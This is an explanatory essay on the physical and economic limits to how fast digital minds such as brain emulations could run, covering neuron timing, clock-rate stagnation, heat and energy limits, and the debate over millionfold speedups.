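# Physical and economic limits on how fast digital minds can run

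## How fast a brain works and how a mind's speed is measured

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer instead of in living tissue. It could be an emulation, which is a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think and act as that brain would, or an artificial mind with no human original. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. A person's speed of thought depends on nerve cells, while a digital mind's would depend on its hardware and on how much hardware somebody will pay for. A digital mind could therefore run faster or slower than a person. At a thousand times a person's speed, it would do a year's worth of thinking in just under nine hours.

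Some limits on how fast a digital mind can run are physical, because signals take time to travel and computing produces heat that must be removed. Others are economic, because machines and electricity cost money and a faster mind generally uses more of both per hour. A mind's speed is measured relative to the human brain, which counts as speed 1.

### The pace of neurons

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief jumps in the voltage across the cell's membrane. A spike in a nerve lasts 0.5 to 2 milliseconds, according to *“Knowing It Before Blocking It,” the ABCD of the Peripheral Nerves*, and the cell then has to recover. For 1 to 2 milliseconds nothing will make it fire again, and for a little longer only an unusually strong stimulus will. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* uses this to derive a ceiling somewhere between 250 and 1,000 spikes per second. *Firing Frequency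 Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016) reports a type of human cortical neuron within that range, which could sustain 338 spikes per second and reach 453 for an instant.

Most neurons fire far less often. The best guess of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is that neurons across the brain average 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Popular accounts often give higher figures, but electrodes tend to pick up busy cells and miss silent ones, and the brain's energy supply could not support much more firing than this.

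A spike travels from one neuron to another along the axon, the neuron's output fibre. *Preclinical Evidence for the Role of Botulinum Neurotoxin A* gives speeds of up to 120 metres per second for axons sheathed in fatty insulation (myelin) and 0.5 to 10 metres per second for axons without it. The finest fibres inside the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are even slower, at about 0.3 metres per second in *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network*. Slow fibres add less delay over short distances. The longest fibres in the human cortex run to about 15 centimetres, and *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports some thick enough that a signal could plausibly cross in 5 milliseconds, at 30 metres per second.

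At the far end, the signal takes 150 to 500 microseconds at body temperature to cross the synapse, the junction between two neurons, by chemical means. *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* reports an average of 1.4 milliseconds from one neuron's spike to the next neuron's, but those cells were closely coupled. A neuron usually adds up many weak inputs, which must first travel along its branching dendrites. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's figure of about 20 milliseconds for a neuron's electrical response to a single input. One step of neural processing therefore takes from one or two milliseconds to about 20.

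The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Jacob Cannell, who uses an estimate of 10 watts in the essay *Brain Efficiency*, suspects that the brain is slow because running slowly saves energy.

### A hundred steps

In the 1980s Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, used these timings to estimate how many steps in a row the brain can take during a quick task. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, observed that human reactions on a wide range of tasks take a few hundred milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, gave the examples of naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun, which people can do in about half a second. If a neuron needs around 5 milliseconds per step, the brain has to finish such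 a task within about 100 steps in a row. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same kinds of tasks and were less general.

The figure of 100 steps is approximate. The same half second holds about 350 steps at 1.4 milliseconds each, or 25 at 20 milliseconds each, and the eye and the mouth take up some of that time. But none of these adjustments comes close to closing a gap of ten thousand or more, so the brain still cannot be running anything like a conventional program, one instruction after another. It has to do a great deal at each step, and it can because it has roughly 100 billion neurons, each connected to thousands of others and all working at once.

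Serial depth is the number of steps in a computation that must happen one after another, however much hardware is available. Parallelism is doing many steps at once on separate hardware. A quick human judgement has little serial depth but enormous parallelism.

That combination makes much faster minds conceivable. A machine organised like a brain would have to complete only about 200 successive steps for each second of thought, though each step would involve a huge amount of computation. Feldman and colleagues noted that electronic switches were already a million times faster than neurons. They thought wiring was the harder problem, since an element on a conventional chip rarely fed as many as six others. The argument covers only quick judgements. At 200 steps per second, an hour of reasoning could contain a chain of about 700,000 steps.

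### Ten bits per second

A brain's speed can also be measured from outside, by what the person gets done. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measured this output in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A good typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute types 2 words, or 10 characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second.

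Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers don't explain the brain's low measured rates. They use a sport in which competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, which separates looking from moving. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and in a record solve the competitor looked at it for 5.5 seconds, a perception rate of just under 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Across a dozen activities, the rates run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Part of that spread probably comes from differences in how researchers count. For example, the rate is 13 bits per second for following spoken English but 39 for speech across 17 languages.

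Even 50 bits per second is a tiny fraction of sensory input. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second, so behaviour uses roughly one bit in a hundred million. A single cortical neuron can convey about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behaviour.

By design, this measure leaves out much of what goes into thinking and acting. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, hitting a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while hitting the same key harder does not. The measure also excludes the work behind a choice. A chess player who spends twenty minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, a rate two thousand times lower than the typist's, but nobody would call that player's brain two thousand times slower. The figure is a fair gauge of how fast people act on the world, but a poor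 gauge of how much computing they do to get there.

### How much computation matches a brain

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOPs per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software.

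The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives perhaps 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. If each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, it can be modeled with one addition, and the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. More detailed models of synapses, neuron firing and learning raise the upper end to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

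These are estimates of what is enough to match a brain's performance. An emulation must meet the stricter standard of reproducing a particular brain, and nobody knows how much biological detail that takes. Carlsmith cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a coarse model of neural populations to 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees seemed to expect a figure between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. That range still covers seven orders of magnitude, and people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample.

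A figure in FLOP per second measures total work rather than speed. If a brain at normal pace takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same brain at a thousand times the pace takes 10¹⁸, but a machine that can do 10¹⁸ won't necessarily run it that fast. Memory and the links that carry data to and from it are often the bottleneck in practice, though Carlsmith assumes they never are. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he had no room to store the strengths of all the synapses, about 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

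### Speedup

A mind's speedup is the number of seconds of its own activity that pass in one second on the clock. A human brain has a speedup of 1. Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind has done, rather than by the calendar. The term applies whether or not the mind has experiences.

An emulation's speedup can be measured exactly, as simulated time divided by computing time. The model advances in small steps of simulated time, perhaps a thousandth of a second each. If the computer runs a thousand of these steps, or one simulated second, in a twentieth of a second, the speedup is 20. People who simulate neural tissue usually quote the inverse, called the real-time factor, which here is 0.05.

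An artificial mind that was not copied from a human has no simulated clock, so its speedup depends on what is compared. If a program writes 60 words per second and a fast typist writes 2, the program's speedup by that measure is 30. But if the program has to write 6,000 words of working to answer a question that a person answers in 100 seconds, it also takes 100 seconds, and its speedup on that task is 1. Bits per second would give a third comparison, with the same problem as in the chess player example. None of these comparisons is the correct one, so a speedup for such a mind means little unless the task and the measure are given.

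### Faster minds and more minds

Extra hardware can be used to run more copies of a mind at the same speed instead of running one copy faster, and sometimes this is much easier. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a single graphics processor from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at a slow brain's pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. Storing the network would take about a thousand such processors, which together could do the arithmetic for a thousand copies at once.

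A thousand copies of a mind running at speed 1 do the same amount of thinking per calendar second as one mind running at speed 1,000. Either could read a thousand books in the time a single copy takes to read one, but only the faster mind could finish a proof sooner than a single copy if each line depends on the line before.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in the 1960s, puts a number on the difference. Let *f* be the fraction of a job that must run in sequence and *N* the number of processors that share the rest. The job then finishes faster by a factor of

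1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *N*).

If 0.1% of the work is serial, a thousand processors make the job about 500 times faster and a million make it 999 times faster. Adding more processors can never make it more than 1,000 times faster.

The same arithmetic applies to a team of minds. If a tenth of a research project has to be done in sequence, a thousand copies of a mind working together finish it almost ten times as fast as one copy would. A single mind sped up 1,000 times finishes it 1,000 times as fast, provided it never has to wait for an experiment or a slower colleague.

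The law limits a single mind in a similar way. Even if a designer gave every simulated neuron its own processor, the hundred or so steps of a quick judgement would still have to happen one after another. Beyond that point, the only way to go faster is to cut latency, the delay before one step's result is available to the next, including signal travel time.

### Heat and cost

Every step also takes energy, and for ordinary computers physics sets a minimum. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM concluded that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

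*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature this Landauer limit comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Two groups confirmed it by experiment in 2012, according to American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (2017), which also gives a sense of scale: a trillion transistors, each erasing a bit a trillion times a second, would give off about 3 kilowatts at the very least. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, does not have to pay this toll at each step.

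Under this limit, a brain using 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith quotes a higher figure of 1.6 × 10²² from Sandberg, who calculated the limit as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, less than half of what the formula gives.

The formula has no term for time, so the minimum energy per erased bit is the same however quickly bits are erased. A mind that erases the same number of bits for each second of its own thought therefore needs the same minimum energy per thought at any speed, though it gives off heat faster when it runs faster. An emulation exactly as efficient as the brain would use 20 joules for each second of its own time, so at a speedup of 1,000 it would draw 20 kilowatts.

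Money works the same way, and it is easy to confuse the two ways of counting it. Cost per calendar second is what it takes to keep a mind running for one second on the clock. Cost per subjective second is what it takes to run the mind for one second of its own time, and it equals the first cost divided by the speedup. Suppose that a mind at speed 1 costs one cent per second, and that its owner then speeds it up a thousand times:

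- If the bill rises to $10 per calendar second, the cost is still 1 cent per subjective second.
- If the bill rises to $50 per calendar second, the cost is 5 cents per subjective second.

A year of the mind's thought takes nine hours in both cases, but it costs the ordinary price in the first and five times as much in the second.

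## The processor core, whose clock rate stopped rising

A conventional processor coordinates its parts with a clock, an electrical signal that repeats billions of times a second. Each repetition is a cycle, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. A core is the part of a processor that works through a list of instructions, and in a cycle it does a small piece of work, such as adding two numbers. A faster clock shortens every step of a computation, including steps that must happen one after another, which extra cores can't speed up. The simplest way to speed up a digital mind would therefore be to run the same chips at a higher clock rate.

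In the 1980s and 1990s, new processors doubled the speed of almost any software every 18 to 20 months, according to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012). In May 2004, Intel cancelled its latest single-core design to concentrate on chips with several cores. Its Pentium processors ran at 3.6 GHz that year, and ten years later its i7 processors ran at 3.5 GHz, with bursts at 3.9 GHz, according to Sperling's *Are Processors Running Out Of Steam?* (2014).

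The industry had expected much higher clock rates. Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed its official forecasts for Muehlhauser's interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014). The forecasts in the 2003 edition were 22.9 GHz for 2013 and 33.4 GHz for 2015. The forecast for 2014 was 28.4 GHz in the 2005 edition and 7.9 GHz in the 2007 edition, but the actual figure was 4.0 GHz.

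### Dennard scaling

The long rise in clock rates depended on shrinking the transistor, the electrical switch from which chips are built. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the effects of reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, κ. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the arithmetic for logic gates, the small groups of transistors that compute functions such as AND and OR. The factor κ is typically 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next.

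- Each gate takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so about twice as many fit on a chip.
- Each gate switches in 1/κ of the time, so the clock can run κ times as fast.
- The wires between gates get shorter, so each gate has only 1/κ as much capacitance to charge. Capacitance is the amount of charge a circuit stores per volt.
- The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. With both reduced to 1/κ, it falls to 1/κ³, a little over a third.

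Power density, here the heat from each square millimetre of chip, is the number of gates times the capacitance, the clock rate and the voltage squared. It changes by a factor of

κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1.

Each generation could therefore have twice the gates and a 40% faster clock without running any hotter.

Chipmakers didn't follow this recipe exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then began to fall with transistor size. Clock rates roughly doubled each generation, much faster than the gates improved, partly because designers divided the work into shorter stages so that a signal passed through fewer gates per cycle. Power density rose about thirtyfold. When DeBenedictis touched a running Intel 8086 processor in 1981, it felt no warmer than anything else. By 2014 a processor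 needed a heat sink to carry away 50 to 200 watts.

### Why voltages stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still leaks through, and it falls exponentially as the voltage drops. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs a 60-millivolt change in voltage to change this current tenfold, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 paper *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (CMOS is the standard type of silicon circuit). Lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts would therefore let up to a hundred times as much current leak through a transistor that is switched off. Shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce the 60 millivolts, which depends on temperature.

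The National Research Council (2011) put the lowest workable threshold voltage at 200 to 300 millivolts and said the supply voltage must be at least three times as high for the transistor to switch quickly. The minimum supply voltage is therefore 0.6 to 0.9 volts, and chips today use about 0.7.

Voltages had nearly stopped falling by the early 2000s. If voltage stays fixed while everything else in Dennard's recipe continues, power density rises by κ², so each generation produces about twice as much heat per unit area as the last. Leakage was also growing, from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. Forecasters expected leakage to exceed switching power by the end of the decade, but it never did. In the 2010s chipmakers cut leakage sharply by adopting fin-shaped transistors called FinFETs, but the clock rate did not start rising again.

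The acceptable amount of heat depended partly on the price of cooling. Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* called 4 GHz a barrier because cooling a processor that gave off 130 watts was too expensive for the mass market. DeBenedictis thinks customers forced the change by refusing to accept more than 200 watts per chip. Muehlhauser had more often heard that the industry chose multiple cores because they were the quickest way to keep improving.

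### What a faster clock costs

Charging a circuit of capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* draws an energy of *CV*² from the power supply. Half of that becomes heat while the circuit charges and the rest when it discharges. If the chip runs at *f* cycles per second, its switching power is

*P* = *CV*²*f*,

where *C* counts only the parts that switch in an average cycle, typically around a tenth of the chip.

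Gates need a higher voltage to switch faster, and a higher voltage raises the energy per operation. A mind run on a faster clock therefore uses more energy for each second of its own time, whereas at a fixed voltage that energy would stay the same and only the power would rise. Over part of the range, speed rises roughly in proportion to voltage, so energy per operation grows as *f*² and power as *f*³. A 20% faster clock then takes 1.44 times the energy per operation and 1.73 times the power, and doubling the clock rate would take four times the energy per operation and eight times the power.

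By the same rule, a 20% slower clock should need 0.8³, or 51%, of the power. IEEE Spectrum's *Why CPU Frequency Stalled* (2008) reported a similar measurement by Intel, in which slowing a core by 20% halved its power use and reduced its performance by only 13%. Two cores at the slower rate therefore used as much power as one at full speed and did 73% more work, if the work could be divided between them. A mind organised like a brain, with few successive steps and a huge amount of work in each, could take full advantage of this.

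The rule is less accurate away from the middle of the range. A little extra energy increases speed a lot at low voltages, but even a lot of extra energy increases it very little at high voltages. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that for a simple circuit of the time, a small gain in speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

Running a chip faster can lower the cost per operation even if each operation uses more energy, because the chip does more work before it wears out or becomes obsolete. According to Ho and colleagues, the H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If its clock ran 20% faster and power followed the cube rule, the electricity would cost about $5,200, but the chip would do 20% more work, so the cost per operation would fall by 11%. In 2014, DeBenedictis thought that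 powering a computer over its lifetime cost about as much as buying it. With costs split that way, the same change would raise the cost per operation by 14%. Neither percentage includes the cost of better cooling.

### Why very slow operation also wastes energy

Running a digital mind more slowly saves energy, but on ordinary chips leakage keeps the energy per thought from falling to almost nothing. A transistor leaks whenever it has power, even when idle, so the energy lost to leakage during each operation grows as operations take longer.

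Lowering the voltage reduces switching energy. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut *CV*² about twelvefold. But the circuit slows down sharply as the voltage nears the threshold, and eventually the extra leakage outweighs the saving. A transistor can in principle switch at just 36 millivolts, but in research reviewed by Ho and colleagues, a multiplier circuit used the least energy per operation at about 0.2 volts, and one estimate puts the practical minimum for a working chip at 0.5 volts. A chip's minimum-energy speed is its speed at the voltage that minimizes energy per operation.

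Suppose each operation at this speed takes 1 unit of switching energy and 0.1 units of leakage energy. If the owner slows the clock a hundredfold at the same voltage, switching still takes 1 unit but leakage takes 10. The total rises from 1.1 units to 11, so each second of the mind's own time takes ten times as much energy.

The owner could get around this by running the mind at the efficient speed for one second in every hundred and cutting the power in between. Chips can do this with extra transistors that disconnect idle circuits. The mind's average speed would be a hundredth of the efficient speed, and each thought would take little extra energy. The hardware would sit idle 99% of the time unless other minds took turns on it.

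### Why fast transistors don't make a terahertz processor

A logic gate takes about 3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to switch while driving three others, according to Miller (2016), in *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*. At 3 GHz a cycle lasts 333 picoseconds, enough for about 110 such switches in a row. Miller attributes the slow clocks to heat, since faster switching needs a higher voltage, and more switches per second would give off more heat even at the same voltage. Going from 3 GHz to a terahertz (1,000 GHz) with no change in voltage would multiply a chip's power by 333, so a 100-watt processor would give off 33 kilowatts.

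Even with perfect cooling, a conventional processor core could not run at a terahertz, because each cycle would last 1 picosecond, a third of the time a single gate needs, and useful work takes a chain of gates in every cycle. Superconducting logic, a different technology, can switch faster.

Signals also take time to travel between gates. A wire's delay is roughly proportional to its resistance times its capacitance. Halving all of a wire's dimensions halves its length but quarters its cross-section, so its resistance doubles. Its capacitance halves, so the delay stays about the same. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022) concludes that wire delay sets a floor below which faster transistors make no difference. Shrinking alone doesn't lower this floor, but chipmakers have lowered it by switching to copper wires and then improving the insulation between them. In one chip that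 *Machines and Algorithms* (2017) describes, wires accounted for about half the delay on the slowest path, so even transistors that switched instantly would only have roughly doubled the chip's clock rate.

Even with better wires, signals could not travel faster than light. In a vacuum, light travels 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock rate of 1.83 GHz, but only 0.3 millimetres per cycle at a terahertz. The H100 is about 28 millimetres across, so a signal at that speed would need almost 100 terahertz cycles to cross it. A clock that fast would only be useful for work done within a tiny region of the chip.

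### Clock rates today

Top clock rates have stayed between about 4 and 6 GHz since the mid-2000s. In *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed*, Haslam (2026) reported leaked specifications for seven Intel desktop chips expected in February 2027. The fastest would run at 5.5 GHz, about 1.5 times the rate of the 2004 Pentium. If software had kept doubling in speed every 18 to 20 months, it would have become at least ten thousand times faster over the same period.

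Hobbyists have pushed processors further with extreme cooling. In May 2026 a Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx ran an Intel Core i9-14900KF at 9.206 GHz, the highest clock rate ever measured on a commercial processor. Wytiwx used liquid helium instead of the usual liquid nitrogen and beat the previous record by just 88 MHz, about 1% (Hofer 2026, *9206 MHz*). The chip ran on a single core with its power limits removed (Omelchenko 2026, *Intel Core i9-14900KF reaches 9.2Ghz setting a new CPU frequency world record*). The result still fell short of the 10 GHz that Intel once promised (PC Gamer, *Overclockers squeeze a record-topping 9.2 GHz out of a 14900KF*).

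Graphics chips, the type most used for AI, generally run at lower clock rates than CPUs and rely on parallelism. Their record is 4.837 GHz, which an AMD team reached with liquid nitrogen cooling (Khullar 2026, *AMD's Radeon RX 9060 XT sets new GPU frequency world record*).

### How much more efficient chips could become

Chips can still improve to use much less energy per operation. Ho and colleagues estimated how much less by adding up the lowest plausible energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them. They assumed 30 to 3,000 switches for each operation on 4-bit numbers, which are very imprecise but adequate for some AI work. They used similarly wide ranges for the energy per switch, the wires' length and capacitance, and the voltage, then drew many random combinations of values from these ranges.

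The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Adjusted for 16-bit numbers, that is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold. DeBenedictis attributes 75% to 90% of a chip's energy use to its wires. The model excludes several alternatives to ordinary chips, including adiabatic circuits, which switch gradually to recover energy.

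Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the gains possible within the present paradigm at about two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. Forethought takes this figure from an estimate by Epoch, the research group where Ho and Erdil worked, so it isn't independent support. Forethought's own calculation uses the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. At roughly 10 erasures per operation on 8-bit numbers, a chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips today do about 10¹³, which is about six and a half orders of magnitude fewer.

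Much of that gap may be impossible to close. Ten erasures per operation leaves almost none for control circuits, and a real switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to work reliably. Forethought calls the work a rough research note.

Even the smaller gain would matter for a digital mind. If Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough to match a brain, an H100 would use about 700 joules for each subjective second. At 207 times the efficiency, that falls to about 3.4 joules, less than the 20 joules a brain uses. The same electricity could then power a mind 207 times as fast, but only if the extra operations could run in parallel, because better efficiency doesn't by itself shorten a clock cycle.

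### From clock cycles to thoughts

Clock rate alone doesn't determine how fast a mind would run. A core spends part of its time waiting for data from memory, which may be why Intel's core lost only 13% of its performance when its clock was slowed by 20%. Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) found no connection between computers' clock rates and the rate at which their memory supplied data.

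A digital mind's speed depends mainly on how many clock cycles each step of thought takes. At 5.5 GHz, 27.5 million cycles pass in the 5 milliseconds that Feldman allowed for one neural step. Suppose that a neuron has 5,000 inputs and that a core adds up one input per cycle, with the data always ready. A core that handled one neuron would finish each step in 5,000 cycles, and the mind would run 5,500 times as fast as a person. But the mind would need 100 billion cores, one for every neuron in the brain. With a million neurons per core, it would need only 100,000 cores, but each step would take 5 billion cycles and the mind would run about 180 times slower than a person. Going from the H100's clock rate to the liquid-helium record would change either result by only a factor of five.

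## A brain sped up a million times, and the heat it would give off

Chips run through their cycles about a million times faster than the busiest neurons fire. Signals in good wires travel at about half the speed of light, which is about a million times faster than in the quickest axons. For these reasons, people have proposed since the 1980s that a mind could run a million times faster than a person's. It would do a year's worth of thinking in 32 seconds. People disagree about how much heat it would give off in that time.

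### The millionfold proposal

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, imagined a machine that would think a million times faster than a human brain. Electronic switches were already much more than a million times faster than synapses, so he expected the speed of signals to set the limit. The machine would be a sapphire block the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels. It would draw 15 megawatts and heat three tons of water a minute almost to boiling. That is a million times the power of a 15-watt brain, so the machine would be no more energy-efficient than a brain. Drexler thought this was a bargain, because ten seconds of operation would use about a dollar's worth of electricity and produce a year's worth of an engineer's design work.

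In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI risk writer Yudkowsky (2008) claimed that a brain could run a million times faster with no extra heat. One operation at a synapse uses about 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), about 5 million times the Landauer limit of roughly 0.003 attojoules per bit. If each operation used a millionth of the energy, a machine could do a million times as many per second on the same power. Yudkowsky said this would not require a smaller brain, a colder one, or reversible or quantum computing.

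The weak point is comparing a synaptic operation with the erasure of a single bit. A synapse stores the strength of a connection, applies it to an incoming signal and adjusts it as the brain learns, which takes many bits. If a synaptic operation took 100 erasures, each using 100 times the Landauer energy to be reliable, the gap would shrink from a factor of 5 million to a factor of 500.

According to Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, Yudkowsky also doubted that a fast mind would have to do as much computation as a brain. He suggested that much of the brain's parallelism might consist of looking up stored answers, to make up for how few steps it can take in sequence. A computer with a 2 GHz clock might then need less total computation to do the same thinking. This could be true of an artificial mind, but an emulation has to reproduce what the original brain does, including the lookups.

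### Cannell's reply

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell accepts that brains are about a million times slower than computers. He thinks this is because the brain already uses nearly as little energy per operation as its kind of hardware allows, and running it faster would multiply its power use. The low voltage of neurons, about 70 millivolts, doesn't explain the brain's pace on its own. Cannell estimates that a digital circuit at such a low voltage could still switch millions of times a second, a thousand times faster than a neuron fires.

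Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts and has a top rate of 1 kilohertz. A brain-like device with the same energy per operation would draw 10 kilowatts at a megahertz, a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz, a million times faster. Cannell puts the brain's surface at 0.01 square metres. Over that area, 10 kilowatts is 100 watts per square centimetre, about the same as a graphics chip. Ten megawatts is 100,000 watts per square centimetre, and a surface that could lose this heat only by glowing would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Cannell's area is too small, since a one-litre sphere has a surface of about 0.048 square metres, but even on that surface the temperature would be about 7,800 kelvins. The more serious problem with the comparison with the sun is that brains and chips stay cool by passing their heat to blood, air or water, not by glowing.

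According to Cannell, a machine with a fixed power budget can have either a large memory that it reads slowly or a small one that it reads fast. The brain has the large, slow kind, and Cannell argues that this is better for a learning machine, which has to store a lifetime of experience.

The 10-megawatt figure assumes that memory is located where the computing happens, as it is in a synapse. Graphics chips keep most of their data in separate memory chips about 3 centimetres away. Cannell calculates that moving all the connection strengths of a brain-sized network over that distance once would take almost 3 kilojoules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second, which is roughly human speed. Running the same design a million times faster would take 300 gigawatts. The brain leaves the connection strengths in place and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which Cannell estimates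 takes about 10,000 times less energy.

### The energy of a bit

Multiplying 10 watts by a million gives 10 megawatts. The claim that engineers could not reduce the 10 watts much is disputed, and it depends on three estimates.

The first concerns errors caused by heat, which jostles every component and can flip a bit stored with too little energy. Cannell gives an error rate of 49% for a bit with 0.02 electronvolts, close to the Landauer limit, and 1% for one with 0.1 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is 0.16 attojoules.) At 1 electronvolt, a whole graphics chip built from single-electron transistors would make about two errors a month. Cannell therefore takes 1 electronvolt as the energy needed for a reliable bit, about 50 times the Landauer limit.

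Cannell next estimates the energy used by wires. He pictures a wire as a row of tiles, each about 1 nanometre long, and assumes that passing a bit from one tile to the next uses one bit energy. Reliable signalling then takes 1 electronvolt per nanometre, or roughly 100 femtojoules per millimetre. (A femtojoule is 1,000 attojoules.) Less reliable signalling with heavy error correction would take about 10 femtojoules per millimetre. These figures match real chips well. Cannell's numbers for the brain imply about a million kilometres of wiring. If all of it carried 10 bits per second, it would need about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts with less reliable signalling.

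Finally, Cannell treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by the amount of charge that flows. Random variation makes the number imprecise unless the amount is large, and precision equivalent to 8 bits takes about 100,000 charge carriers. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

These minimums add up to 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the brain's 10. So even on Cannell's own figures, a perfected machine could run a million times faster than a brain on 0.2 to 2 megawatts. The higher figure is more realistic because circuits that switch at a gigahertz need higher voltages than neurons do.

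### What the critics showed

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the blogger DaemonicSigil disputed all three estimates. On errors, DaemonicSigil pointed out that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a circuit can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only the Landauer minimum has to become heat. Cannell answered that every conventional computer does waste all of it, and that recovering it requires reversible computing, which almost nobody was working on.

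DaemonicSigil saw no need to use analog arithmetic for synapses. By this account, Cannell's multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, while the minimum for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, the energy needed to erase the 16 input bits. Cannell called this nonsense because it ignored the energy a reliable bit requires and all the wiring inside a real multiplier.

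Yudkowsky assumed that a synaptic operation uses 15,000 attojoules, which is about 16 times Cannell's minimum and about 300,000 times DaemonicSigil's. Dividing 10 megawatts by these factors gives roughly 640 kilowatts for Cannell's minimum and 34 watts for DaemonicSigil's.

Estimates for ordinary chips are much closer to Cannell's figure. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's study of chip efficiency puts its central estimate of the limit at about 210 attojoules per operation on 4-bit numbers. Their adjustment for 16-bit numbers implies that the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. An 8-bit operation would then take about 850 attojoules, compared with Cannell's 6,000 electronvolts, or 960 attojoules. At the same limit, the mind that needed 3.4 joules per subjective second would draw 3.4 megawatts at a millionfold speedup. A factor of five either way gives a range of 0.7 to 17 megawatts.

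Cannell fared worst in the argument about wires. A bit can be moved without being erased, and DaemonicSigil gave the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why the tile picture fails for real wires. If the voltage at one end of a 0.1-millimetre wire rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring tiles therefore never hold different bits, and no bit has to be copied from one to the next.

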